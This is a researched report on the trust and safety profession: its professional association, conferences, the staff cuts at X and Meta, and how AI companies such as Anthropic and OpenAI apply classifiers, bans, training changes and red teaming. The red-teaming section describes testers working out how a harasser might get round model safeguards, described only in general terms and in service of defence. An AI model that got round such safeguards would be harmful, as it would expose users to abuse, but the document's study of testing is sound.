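# The trust and safety profession and generative AI, 2020 to 2025

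## How trust and safety became a profession

Trust and safety is the paid work of setting and enforcing the rules of online services and protecting their users from abuse. People in the field work for social networks, marketplaces, dating apps and game companies, and for contractors that review material for these companies. The occupation gained a professional association in 2020 and went through heavy staff cuts from 2022. It has since taken on the problems of generative AI, models that produce text, images, audio or video on request.

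The best-known part of trust and safety is content moderation, which means deciding whether a post, image or account breaks the rules. In *About Us*, the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) also includes people who write policy, fight financial fraud, answer requests from the police, handle safety incidents, analyse data, and build the software that applies the rules automatically. The association puts the workforce at more than 100,000 worldwide but gives no breakdown. Shulruff and Menking (2026) write in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From* that most of these professionals are not content moderators. This is more plausible for the platforms' own employees, whom they set out to study, than for the whole workforce, because many moderators work for contractors.

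Trust and safety decisions can be serious at any level. One interviewee, identified by the pseudonym Chloe, described a woman in Saudi Arabia who asked a platform to remove material related to women's right to drive. Chloe reasoned that leaving it up would not change Saudi law and "might get that woman killed."

### A team built in a crisis

Zoom, the video-call company, had almost no trust and safety staff at the start of 2020. *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year*, by Maxim, Parecki and Cornett, describes a business service where one customer support specialist handled abuse reports and a support manager helped with the harder ones. Most reports concerned large online sex and drug parties, whose organisers reported one another to try to get competitors removed. When the pandemic brought schools, churches and community groups onto Zoom, strangers began breaking into their meetings.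 The first intruders were often students disrupting lessons to get out of class. Later intruders traded leaked meeting credentials on social media and arrived in large groups with hateful or illegal material.

Zoom's analysts received reports by email in order of arrival, so the oldest cases and the most insistent complainants came ahead of the most serious cases. Few emails had enough information to investigate, so analysts had to write back to people who were already upset. Zoom froze new features for 90 days. In May 2020 it made trust and safety a standalone team under an experienced lawyer, who recruited from marketing, legal, support and engineering. Most of the recruits were new to the work. The team rebuilt the whole reporting process so that users could report an intruder from inside the meeting, software attached the relevant data and ranked cases by severity, and analysts could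 read a case and act on it from one screen. Two years later Zoom had a core team of 27 and about 35 specialists in other departments.

Zoom needed rules next because it was about to open a public directory of events. The team showed executives slides advertising invented events that fell in grey areas of the draft rules, polled the executives before they could discuss their answers, and brought the most disputed cases back to a second meeting. A professor had advised starting with light rules, since a company can easily add rules but can rarely withdraw them. This account calls for some caution because Maxim and colleagues are describing their own success. Their more general claim that trust and safety teams usually begin after something bad has happened also draws on what other companies told them.

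### From a law school conference to an association

For decades companies said little about trust and safety work. In *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan say this was because staff had received threats, companies were unsure how far competitors could lawfully coordinate, and publishing their methods would help people evade them. Practitioners passed on what they knew through mentoring and conversations over coffee, and legislators knew very little of it.

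In spring 2017, Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University in California, read a draft of the bill that became FOSTA, a US law exposing websites to liability over sex trafficking and prostitution. He concluded that the drafters did not know how internet companies moderated content. He decided to arrange a conference at which companies would give facts and figures on the record, which took ten months and more than 100 phone calls, according to his *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*. In February 2018, a dozen companies did so before more than 200 people, and similar conferences followed in Washington, New York and Brussels. Some companies had laughed when Goldman asked for their organisation charts, but by 2022 Zoom had published its own, as Goldman (2022) noted in *My Trustcon 2022 Keynote Talk*.

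The people who came to Santa Clara enjoyed meeting one another, and Goldman wanted to create a lasting organization for them. An existing professional association commissioned a market analysis from him but decided not to pursue the idea for the time being. He went ahead with Clara Tsao, who had worked on content moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, who had spoken for Pinterest at the conference. Tsao incorporated TSPA in November 2019. Alexander Macgillivray and Denelle Dixon joined the board early the next year, and the five directors announced TSPA publicly on 17 June 2020.

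In *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety*, Cai, Macgillivray and colleagues promised members a network of peers, a job board, career training and workshops on mental health. The twelve founding supporters included Facebook, Google, Twitter, Airbnb, Pinterest, Match Group and the Wikimedia Foundation. A sister body, the Trust & Safety Foundation, would pay for research and public education, starting with $2 million from the outsourcing firm Cognizant. The founders said neither organisation would lobby for corporate supporters or anyone else.

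Members join as individuals. TSPA admits practitioners, students and job-seekers who hope to enter the field, and people in universities and civil society whose work bears directly on it. It gained 544 members in the first half of 2025, according to its *Community, Unpredictability, and the Power of Showing Up* (2025). Companies still supply much of the money. TSPA's year-end letter, *Cheers to Another Year*, thanks the trust and safety teams of more than 35 corporate supporters, whose contributions pay its staff salaries. The ban on lobbying keeps those companies from using TSPA to promote their policy positions, but it also prevents the association from campaigning for its members. When Goldman urged practitioners in 2022 to make themselves heard on regulation, he recommended going through their own employer's government affairs team.

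### A glossary, a standard and a journal

Other organisations soon followed TSPA. Former Facebook employees founded the Integrity Institute, a network of individual practitioners, in 2021. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, formed in February of that year, consists of companies that have agreed on a framework of best practices. One of its first projects was a glossary, and Badiei and colleagues, who worked on it, list professionalising the field among their aims. They defined terms as practitioners use them, rather than as critics think practitioners should. They also dropped "data protection" because the privacy profession already had its own glossary, tied to its professional certifications.

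CELE, an Argentine research centre on freedom of expression, wrote in its reply to the public consultation that trust and safety is "a way of grouping certain practices within private corporations", and that calling it a discipline would suggest a consensus about the problems that may not exist. Badiei and colleagues took no position on whether it is an academic discipline, but agreed that broad consensus was lacking, especially between regions of the world. Shulruff and Menking point to a 2025 international standard, which they credit to the partnership, as a sign that the field is settling on the name "trust and safety" over alternatives such as "integrity work".

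Stanford University became a base for trust and safety research through the Stanford Internet Observatory, which published the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety*. In September 2022 the observatory and the Trust & Safety Foundation held a research conference for academics and practitioners. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Announcing the First Annual Trust and Safety Research Conference, September 29-30, 2022* (2022) offered authors peer-reviewed publication in the journal. A successor has since taken over the observatory's work, and Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *The Trust and Safety Research Conference* lists the fifth conference for 1 and 2 October 2026.

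### TrustCon

TSPA's conference, TrustCon, was first held in Palo Alto two days before the Stanford event. TSPA's *TrustCon 2022 Recap* (2022) puts attendance at nearly 800, including online participants. The regional online figures add up to more than 460, which leaves somewhat over 300 who attended in person. TaskUs, an outsourcing firm that has sponsored the conference, also gives a figure of 300-odd for that year.

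| Year | Attendance | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nearly 800, more than 460 of them online | Over 30 sessions in person, plus an online programme |
| 2023 | More than 870 | Over 175 sessions |
| 2024 | Over 1,300 | 63 presentations, 41 panels, 21 lightning talks, 16 workshops |
| 2025 | 1,384 | 69 presentations, 42 panels, 21 workshops and roundtables |
| 2026 | Nearly 1,400 | Many sessions closed to the press |

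The later figures come from TSPA's *TrustCon 2023 Wrap-Up* (2023), *Celebrating Community and Collaboration* (2024) and *TrustCon 2025* (2025), and, for 2026, from the technology journalist Magid's *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* (2026). In-person attendance roughly quadrupled in three years, but nearly all of that growth came by 2024. The first three conferences sold out, so limited places may have held attendance down, and flat attendance since then is weak evidence about the size of the occupation.

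Generative AI was already a main subject at TrustCon in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT. KPMG's *Highlights from TrustCon 2023* (2025), written by staff who attended, describes it as practitioners' greatest concern, with few definitive solutions in sight. It reports that platforms talked about using AI to find and remove prohibited material faster, and about the disinformation and deepfakes that AI would let others produce in bulk. A year later, TSPA (2024) listed generative AI among the conference themes.

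It is hard to say how much of the TrustCon programme covered AI, because TSPA counts sessions by format and not by subject. TSPA gave AI no track of its own, so talks on it went under other tracks. The seven tracks in TSPA's *Sponsorship + CFP Now Available for TrustCon 2024* follow the functions of the job, such as engineering, investigations, operations and policy. TSPA's *TrustCon 2025 Call for Proposals* added only one track, on child safety. By contrast, Stanford's *Trust and Safety Research Conference 2024 Agenda* (2024) has one session on AI for content moderation and another on AI, security and online behaviour.

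Classifying AI under the old functions fits the view of Del Harvey, who built Twitter's trust and safety organisation and succeeded Cai as chair of TSPA's board in 2025. She spoke at TrustCon 2026 alongside David Orr, head of safeguards at the AI company Anthropic. According to Magid, she argued there that AI safety is the next evolution of trust and safety rather than a new discipline, because it requires the skills practitioners developed to fight spam and abusive content.

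### Whether it is a profession

Medicine and law are the usual models of a profession. Their members complete set training, hold a licence, answer to an ethical code, and can refuse an employer or client on professional grounds. Shulruff and Menking call trust and safety a profession throughout their study but concede in a footnote that it arguably does not yet qualify, since it requires no formal education, training or licence. They add that the line between occupation and profession has blurred, citing TSPA, the glossaries and new university courses.

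Training has advanced furthest. TSPA maintains a curriculum that volunteers wrote, and its *Past Events* page lists a separate skills day for members at the 2025 summit in Singapore. Stanford's *Teaching Trust & Safety*, a conference workshop, brought together instructors from six universities, including Columbia, Cornell Tech and Johns Hopkins. People don't need any of this training to enter the field. The practitioners who told Shulruff and Menking what they had studied named political science, social work, psychology, computer science, law and the humanities, and many of the older ones had entered the field by accident.

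Trust and safety has no professional licence, which weakens any ethical code because a practitioner who breaks it risks losing a job but not the right to practise. The partnership's best practices are commitments by companies and do not give an individual employee grounds to refuse an instruction.

The interviews are most useful on the hardest test, independence from the employer. Shulruff and Menking spoke to 47 current or former practitioners between June 2023 and July 2024. Thirty were women, 35 lived in North America, and 34 had at least ten years' experience. Most were or had been managers or directors, though 13 had once worked as content moderators. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes and drew the categories from what people said.

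Shulruff and Menking found that the expertise lies largely in handling emotion and relationships: hearing out people who disagree passionately, checking one's own biases, and translating between engineers, lawyers and the public. They report hypervigilance, isolation and despair among their interviewees, but argue that the sensitivity that exposes people to this harm also makes them good at the job. Earlier research had mostly treated emotion as the way the work harms people. One interviewee, whom they call Corinne, had to persuade managers that her own experience of mental illness or trauma helped her take in graphic material, because they feared it would make the work too triggering.

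Interviewees' most common motive by far was to protect users. They also described having heavy responsibility but limited power to act on it. Colleagues saw them as a cost, or as the people who block new products. Leaders in the United States made decisions for staff in regional offices, whose working day overlapped with theirs by three or four hours. Several interviewees expected automation, outside vendors and regulation to narrow their discretion further. One, Erin, thought the field would "formalize and professionalize a little bit" and become less flexible as a result. Formal status has tended to protect practitioners' judgement in older professions, but she expected it to have the opposite effect in trust and safety.

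In an earlier study, published in 2023, Denyer Willis interviewed 64 practitioners, observed a cross-company group, and concluded that practitioners focus mainly on protecting their companies. Shulruff and Menking acknowledge the disagreement. Their own method makes a favourable finding more likely, because they recruited at professional events and through participants' contacts, all but two of the 47 participants still worked in the technology sector, and people describing their own motives seldom put their employer first. Denyer Willis could compare what people said with what they did. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can enter the work to protect users and spend much of the day on what the company needs.

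The employer decides how much trust and safety work gets done and whether the team exists at all. Maxim and colleagues, who had to ask Zoom's leadership to let the team settle hard cases by its own procedures, observe that executives usually make the controversial decisions when a team is young. Layoffs had spread through the industry by the time of the interviews, and an interviewee called Carolyn said that every department was feeling them but that trust and safety "is usually really gutted."

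## Staff cuts at Twitter/X, Meta and other platforms

Twitter is the best-documented case of the deep staff cuts that Carolyn described. Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. In June 2023 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, used its legal powers to demand staffing figures from X. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the figures for the day before the takeover and for 31 May 2023.

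| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety staff, employees and contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Engineers working on trust and safety | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Moderators on Twitter's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Outsourced moderators | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |

Twitter cut half its workforce almost at once, according to *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025). It cut a smaller share of its trust and safety staff, 30%, but lost four in five of its safety engineers, who build the tools that moderators use. It kept nearly nine in ten of its outsourced moderators.

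It is unclear whether the 4,062 includes the moderators. If it does, all other trust and safety staff fell from 1,342 to 493, a loss of 63%. But X may have counted moderators separately, since it reported only 111 trust and safety staff in the Asia-Pacific region alongside more than 2,000 outsourced moderators there. In that case, the 30% applies only to the other staff.

X supplied these numbers itself, and eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* says several of X's first answers were incorrect, incomplete or irrelevant. The numbers do not show how many people left and how many joined between the two dates, or what X did with its staff after May 2023. Other counts are harder to use. Life After Hate, an American charity that helps people leave extremist groups, cites press reports that the trust and safety team shrank from about 230 employees to about 20, a drop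 that matches none of the figures X gave eSafety.

Users waited longer for an answer after the cuts. Twitter's median response time to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages, where it had no automated detection and relied on reports alone. Twitter also received roughly a fifth more Australian reports of hateful conduct per day than before, which may account for some of the delay. It upheld fewer than 1% of those reports both before and after the takeover.

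### Hate speech after the takeover

*Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) tracked 195 users who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022. Tweets counted as hateful if they contained any of 49 hateful terms and Perspective, Google's classifier for abusive comments, rated them as toxic. The proportion of hate speech among these users quadrupled after Musk arrived, then settled at a lower level that was still above the previous month's. A separate sample of the whole platform also showed a marked rise in hateful tweets. Hickey and colleagues said their methods could not prove that the takeover caused either increase. Blackwell cites the study when she writes that the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled, but that figure applies only to the 195 users.

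In a follow-up covering the period to June 2023, *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) estimate that weekly hateful posts in their English-language sample rose from 2,179 to 3,246, or about 50%, while overall posting rose 8%. They dropped one slur from the earlier list because people often used it without targeting any group. Posts with a transphobic slur more than tripled, even with the peak week left out. Likes on hateful posts also rose, but the paper gives the increase as 70% in one place and as a doubling in another.

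The rise in hateful posts is well supported, but it is much harder to say how much of it the staff cuts caused. The rise began just before Musk took control, when the old staff were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users expected looser moderation and acted early.

In *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?*, Barrie (2022) tracked 961 accounts close to far-right networks. After Musk took over Twitter, their posts drew 70% more retweets, allowing for how much they posted, compared with a 28% increase for a comparison group of other accounts. Barrie attributes the rise to sympathetic users becoming more active, though he could not rule out a change in how Twitter's algorithm ranked posts.

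On 24 November 2022, Musk announced an amnesty for suspended accounts after 72% of voters in his own online poll backed it (Associated Press, *Musk says granting 'amnesty' to suspended Twitter accounts*, 2022). X told eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, that it had reinstated 6,103 accounts, 194 of them suspended for hateful conduct, and had given none of them extra scrutiny. eSafety understands that number to cover Australia only, and press reports put the worldwide figure at 62,000.

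In April 2023 X also removed its protections for transgender people from the hateful conduct policy. That same month, a boycott of Bud Light over an advertisement with a transgender woman led to a surge of abuse, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of even this fairly precise change. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, blamed the combination of fewer staff and returning offenders, but the evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

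Twitter's enforcement was already weak before the takeover. In a study of English tweets from 2020, only 3.6% of the hateful ones were gone after a month. For a later study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day, 21 September 2022, and checked five months later which were still online. About 80% of the hateful tweets were, and those calling for violence were no more likely to have been removed than the rest. The takeover happened during those five months, so the result can't be attributed to either management alone, and the amnesty may have restored some deleted tweets.

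Tonneau and colleagues also simulated moderation in which software ranked tweets and people reviewed the worst first. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, this prevented about a quarter of the engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Tweets in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese went almost unmoderated. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost around 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. On these estimates, Twitter had too few moderators even before it cut staff.

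X says it now limits the reach of hateful posts instead of removing them. It told the regulator that it had labelled more than 700,000 posts and that labelled posts got 81% less reach. Hickey and colleagues found that the average hateful post received 2.7 likes after the takeover, up from 2.4 before. Both can be true if X labels only a small share of the posts that the researchers count as hateful.

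### Cuts at other platforms

No other platform has had to publish figures as detailed as X's. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut 21,000 jobs across the company. The Shorenstein Center's *Information quality may decrease as companies cut back on trust and safety* quotes an assessment that these cuts had "an outsized effect" on trust and safety. Google cut Jigsaw, its unit that develops tools against hate speech and disinformation, by at least a third, according to Life After Hate. CNBC reported that Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, ended the contracts of all nine members of its outside safety council in May 2024.

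These cuts were part of a much larger wave of layoffs. Technology companies shed nearly 160,000 jobs in 2022 and another 101,000 in the first six weeks of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *US Tech Layoffs Shrink 'Trust & Safety' Teams Endangering Compliance* (2023). In Jackson's *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (2025), a podcast discussion, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist who is chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, doubted that safety staff fared worse than their colleagues and said he had little data to show that they had. He made exceptions for Meta's partnership teams and its user researchers, whose job was to ask people about their bad experiences on the service. Carolyn's view that trust and safety is usually gutted may be true of particular companies, but nobody has shown that it is true of the industry.

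In January 2025 Meta replaced fact-checking by outside organisations with notes written by users, scaled back automated detection and demotion of posts, and announced that it would move trust and safety teams from California to Texas. It also added exceptions to its hate speech policy that permit some attacks on women, immigrants and transgender people. These rule changes leave moderators less to enforce, so they could have a large effect on users even without layoffs.

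Automation has replaced some staff. Reuters reported in October 2024 that TikTok was laying off several hundred people, many of them in Malaysia, as it shifted more moderation to automated systems. *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety* (Jackson, 2025) says that at Meta, large language models took over impact assessments that people used to lead. Impact assessment is also trust and safety work, though a different job from reviewing posts.

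By July 2026 the consultancy PwC was describing automation as an established trend. Its *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) says automation is reducing routine moderation and making complex, high-consequence cases more important. PwC advises companies on such changes, so it has some interest in the forecast. Tonneau and colleagues give a reason to keep people in the process, because none of the classifiers they tested could catch most hate speech without also flagging a great deal of harmless material. The classifiers were, however, good at ranking posts for a human to check.

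### Cost and politics

The simplest explanation for the cuts is money. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and when share prices fell, their executives began to treat trust and safety as a cost. This fits the timing of the 2022 and 2023 layoffs, which affected every kind of department, but it does not explain Meta's new hate speech rules two years later. In *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (2025), Dean Jackson, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, adds that companies spending so much on AI were never in desperate need of savings.

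Jackson puts more weight on politics. American conservatives accused platforms of censoring them, on evidence he considers thin, and pursued the accusation through lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats. Representative Jim Jordan led hearings on the platforms' contacts with the Biden administration. Meta announced its changes two months after Donald Trump won the 2024 election and shortly before he took office, which strongly suggests a political motive. Musk's cuts at Twitter served two of his aims, lower costs and lighter moderation.

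Companies may also have learned that scaling back moderation costs them little. Advertisers left X after the takeover, but Jackson sees some evidence of their return, and Meta's share price reached a record after January 2025. The share price is a poor measure of what investors think about moderation, since Meta was promoting its AI plans at the same time.

### What practitioners said

Three interview and workshop studies record how people in the field saw their position. For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 professionals from gaming, marketplace and AI companies, against the background of the 2022 and 2023 layoffs. Shulruff and Menking summarise the findings as harm to well-being from extreme content, insecure jobs and public misunderstanding of the work. Jackson quotes one participant's theory that companies were testing "how little moderation they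 can do". Another still believed the work makes a company money, because advertisers will not let their ads appear next to white supremacist posts.

Blackwell's study predates the layoffs and suggests that they worsened problems the field already had. In June and July 2022 she ran six online workshops with 33 people from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations, and asked them to list the obstacles to good moderation and design a better system. Participants complained of too little investment, leaders who put new products ahead of known risks, and burnout. She recruited them through her own network, and most were Western and highly educated.

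Weigl and Bodó (2025), in *Trust and Safety*, examined whether trust and safety teams can connect a company's interests with the public's. They interviewed 19 people, from moderators to executives, including some who worked outside platforms. They concluded that staff lack the visibility, resources and authority to play that role, and that many companies were giving the work lower priority.

The lack of visibility became a public argument in July 2025. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, went to TrustCon after waiting more than half a year for any leader in the field to resign in protest or criticise the retreat on the record. In Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), he wrote that the silence looked like surrender. The sessions he found dealt with practical matters such as "nudification" apps, age checks and moderators' mental health.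 Charlotte Willner, TSPA's executive director, told him, "The entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you." In her opening address, she had spoken of failing norms and institutions but named no company.

Dozens of readers replied, and Newton published their objections in Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025). They wrote that executives made the decisions, so he was blaming the wrong people, and that anyone who spoke out might never find another job in the shrinking industry. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work succeeds only behind the scenes, through enforcement guidance and internal persuasion. Others feared for their safety and recalled the harassment of Yoel Roth after he quit as Twitter's head of trust and safety.

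Most of these replies give reasons for the silence and don't dispute that it happened. They are most convincing when they reject the idea that individual protest would have worked, since several readers said they had no leverage over their employers. Newton's criticism is more convincing when applied to senior people with savings and a reputation, although Roth's case shows that seniority offers little protection.

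Speaking up soon became riskier for foreign staff. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the US State Department had sent consular officers a cable about H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled workers from abroad. Officers were to check applicants' CVs and LinkedIn profiles for work in fields including content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety. Such work did not automatically bar an applicant, but officers were to seek a refusal if they found that the person had been responsible for, or complicit in, censoring protected speech in the United States. Many practitioners routinely remove Americans' posts as part of their job, which the government's allies already called censorship.

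### Decline or compliance

*The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026), by the law professors Danielle Citron and Ari Waldman, argues that the field is turning into compliance work rather than dying, with paperwork replacing a broad effort to make services healthy. Citron has advised technology companies on abuse since 2009, and Waldman has done field research inside them. They and Newton link the shift to the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 European Union law that requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services and submit to audits. Newton thinks the DSA drew attention towards Europe and let companies relax in the United States, where the law requires much less of them.

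In the podcast discussion with Jackson, Waldman explained how a demanding law can produce modest results. Lawyers turn the statute into a policy, product managers turn the policy into a plan, and engineers turn the plan into code. The meaning shifts at each stage. Once a single department is responsible for safety, the people who design the product may stop thinking about it. He said this would have been a problem even without the layoffs.

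Jackson asked why legal duties should limit what companies do when they could serve as a minimum to build on. He blamed the harms he associates with the decline, such as AI spam and violent hate speech, on companies that feared no consequences. One of Newton's correspondents, who works at a large platform, defended the DSA in much the same way, saying that it sets a higher minimum without stopping companies from doing more, whereas the earlier idealism "did not work". Practitioners seem to agree that they need the law's help. In an Integrity Institute survey of its members, 84% wanted more regulation of social media.

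The DSA does little to explain the cuts, since it gives companies more to do, but it helps explain which work survived. At TrustCon, practitioners told Newton that new laws had forced their employers to take child safety seriously, and that they were now building age checks and systems to detect grooming. The cuts also partly fit Citron and Waldman's account. X lost most of its safety engineers and kept most of its outsourced moderators, while Meta's layoffs hit its user researchers hard. Both companies thus lost people who could find or fix problems in the product before anyone filed a report.

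Citron and Waldman suggest that trust and safety workers form a union, which would address the complaint that individuals have no leverage. Jackson finds this the most exciting part of their argument but doubts it will succeed, because the federal board that protects union organising has been weakened after a campaign led by technology executives. Allen has seen some of the people who lost their jobs move to regulators and civil society groups, where they can also press the platforms from outside.

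## Platform safety staff and methods at OpenAI and other AI companies

Some trust and safety staff moved to companies that build generative AI, a few of them before the layoffs began. The number who moved is unknown. Magid writes that many of the people at TrustCon in 2026 now work on making AI safer, but he gives no number, and some of them may do that work at the platforms where they already had jobs. The available record covers only a few senior careers. It shows which skills AI companies wanted but has no information about outsourced moderators, whose moves leave little public trace.

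### Willner, Nimmo and Irwin

Dave Willner started at Facebook in 2008, helping users reset their passwords. He joined the company's original team of moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He later built the community policy team at Airbnb and left in 2021. He then worked for OpenAI as a consultant and became its first head of trust and safety.

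Willner stepped down as OpenAI's head of trust and safety in July 2023 and stayed on as an adviser. TheWrap's *OpenAI's Head of Trust and Safety Steps Down for Advisory Role* quotes his explanation that both OpenAI and his young children were in a "high-intensity phase". According to his profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he later co-founded Zentropi, which makes a small language model for labelling content.

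Ben Nimmo studied medieval languages and worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe, where he first came across Russian influence campaigns. He taught himself how fake accounts worked, led investigations at the research firm Graphika, and spent three years at Meta. He joined OpenAI as an investigator in early 2024. In *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), a recorded OpenAI discussion, he said he wanted to find out where AI fitted into operations he had studied for a decade.

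Ella Irwin had worked at Google, Amazon and Twilio before she joined Twitter in June 2022. She took over trust and safety there after Yoel Roth left, and she resigned in June 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported. Stability AI, which makes image generators, then hired her as its first senior vice president of integrity, as it announced in *Introducing Our New SVP of Integrity, Ella Irwin*. She soon moved to Meta. The Org's *Ella Irwin*, a directory entry, dates her arrival to July 2024 and lists her as head of AI trust in Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Credo AI's *Ella Irwin*, a conference biography, also describes her as leading generative AI safety at Meta. Because Meta is both a platform and an AI developer, Irwin would be hard to classify in a count of people who "left platforms for AI".

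### Enforcing a usage policy

Like platforms, AI companies start with written rules. A usage policy sets out what people may use the model for. Anthropic's Safeguards team writes the company's policy. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how outside specialists in terrorism, child safety and other fields then try difficult prompts to find gaps. One such exercise before the 2024 US election raised concern that Claude, Anthropic's model, might give voters outdated information, so the company added a banner directing them to a service that provided official information.

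Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories such as "harassment" or "allowed", check users' requests and the model's answers. Three months before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI offered developers free classifiers for sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm text in *New and improved content moderation tooling* (2022). Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several run at once during a conversation, each checking for one kind of harm. Anthropic also uses hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of uploaded images with a database of known child abuse material.

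People review some of what the software flags. Anthropic's early account, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes queues of borderline cases for staff to decide and regular audits of the classifiers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists a similar combination of automated detection, user reports and human review.

Platform moderators would also recognise the penalties. OpenAI tells users that it typically issues a warning or blocks the reply, and bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. If someone uses its tools to assist violence, OpenAI aims to revoke their access immediately and ban their other accounts. Users of both companies can appeal.

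User reports are probably much less useful to an AI company than to a social network, where strangers see abusive posts and complain about them. A chatbot conversation usually has one human reader, who asked for the content, and a fraudster will not report his own request. An AI company that relied on reports alone, as Twitter did for direct messages, would miss most misuse.

Anthropic has published totals for its account bans since 2024. It banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of that year, according to its *Platform Security* (2025), and 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and the July edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

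About 3.5% of Anthropic's banned users appealed in each of the last two periods. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% (1,700 of 52,000) to 11% (42,000 of 398,000). Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. Because so few banned users appeal, the error rate across all bans could be higher or lower than these shares. Ban totals are also a poor measure of harm, because Anthropic bans people for opening an account from an unsupported country as well as for abuse.

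OpenAI's figures cannot be used for comparison because its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers only users in the European Union, and the company reports warnings under the heading for suspensions.

### Changing the model itself

An AI company can change the system that writes the text, whereas a platform can delete a user's post but can't control what the user writes next. Anthropic's Safeguards staff discuss with the training teams which requests Claude should decline and how it should handle sensitive ones. When testing reveals harmful answers, the teams can change the reward model, which scores answers during training, or the system prompt, which gives the model instructions before each conversation.

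Anthropic can also intervene while someone is using Claude. If a classifier detects what looks like an attempt to produce spam or malware, software can add instructions that steer Claude's next answer. In a narrow set of cases, the software stops the answer altogether.

The second big difference is testing before release. Anthropic tests its models with requests that clearly violate its policy, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Another copy of the model grades the answers, and people check the grading. For weapons and cyberattacks, the company works with governments and private firms to measure how much the model would help an attacker. When it tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that spammers could use the tool to produce and spread more spam. Before launch, it built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

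David Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said at TrustCon 2026 that a practical reason for this caution is that retraining a model after release takes a lot of time and computing power. According to Magid, Orr's staff plan for misuse by several kinds of people, including skilled criminals, "chaos actors" and people who mean well.

OpenAI trains its reasoning models on the text of its safety policies and runs a separate model, Safety Reasoner, to check outputs against those policies. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI writes that it often launches a product under strict rules and adjusts them as it learns how people use it. Zoom's trust and safety team, by contrast, had been advised to start with light rules. In some OpenAI launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing.

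Anthropic and OpenAI use very similar methods but organise the work differently. Anthropic puts policy, enforcement, engineering and threat investigation in one team. OpenAI refers to several integrity and safety teams and has a separate group for intelligence and investigations. At both companies, safety staff appear to have a say in how the product behaves, which Weigl and Bodó's interviewees at platforms mostly lacked. The evidence for this comes from the companies themselves and does not show how often safety staff are overruled about a launch.

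### Red teaming

Part of the testing is red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. The US military coined the term for soldiers who played the enemy in exercises, and cybersecurity firms adopted it for staff who attack their own employer's systems. According to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024), a tester at an AI company plays a harasser or a trafficker, works out how that person might get round the safeguards, and judges whether the model's answer is harmful. Testers may also play an innocent user at risk, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants diet advice.

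Large companies employ full-time red teams, and smaller ones can hire specialist firms. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts, most of them from trust and safety or cybersecurity, to test it. Anthropic had earlier recruited several hundred untrained online workers and told them to "make the AI behave badly". At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, over 2,000 volunteers attacked several companies' models.

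Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming is repeating the history of content moderation. Social networks first let their own engineers decide what counted as harmful, often by gut feeling, and underestimated the abuse that women and minorities faced. AI companies also drew up their lists of harms internally. The platforms then passed moderation to contractors, often overseas, whose workers had less job security and protection, and AI companies have begun to do the same with red teaming. Red teamers employed by the companies have more secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find.

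The psychological comparison between content moderators and red teamers has the most research behind it. Moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder from the material they review. Red teamers see similar material and also have to think it up. Gillespie and colleagues warn of moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code, and compare it with the strain on undercover police. They also question the claim that red-teaming events were safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, arguing that people who need help often do not ask for it.

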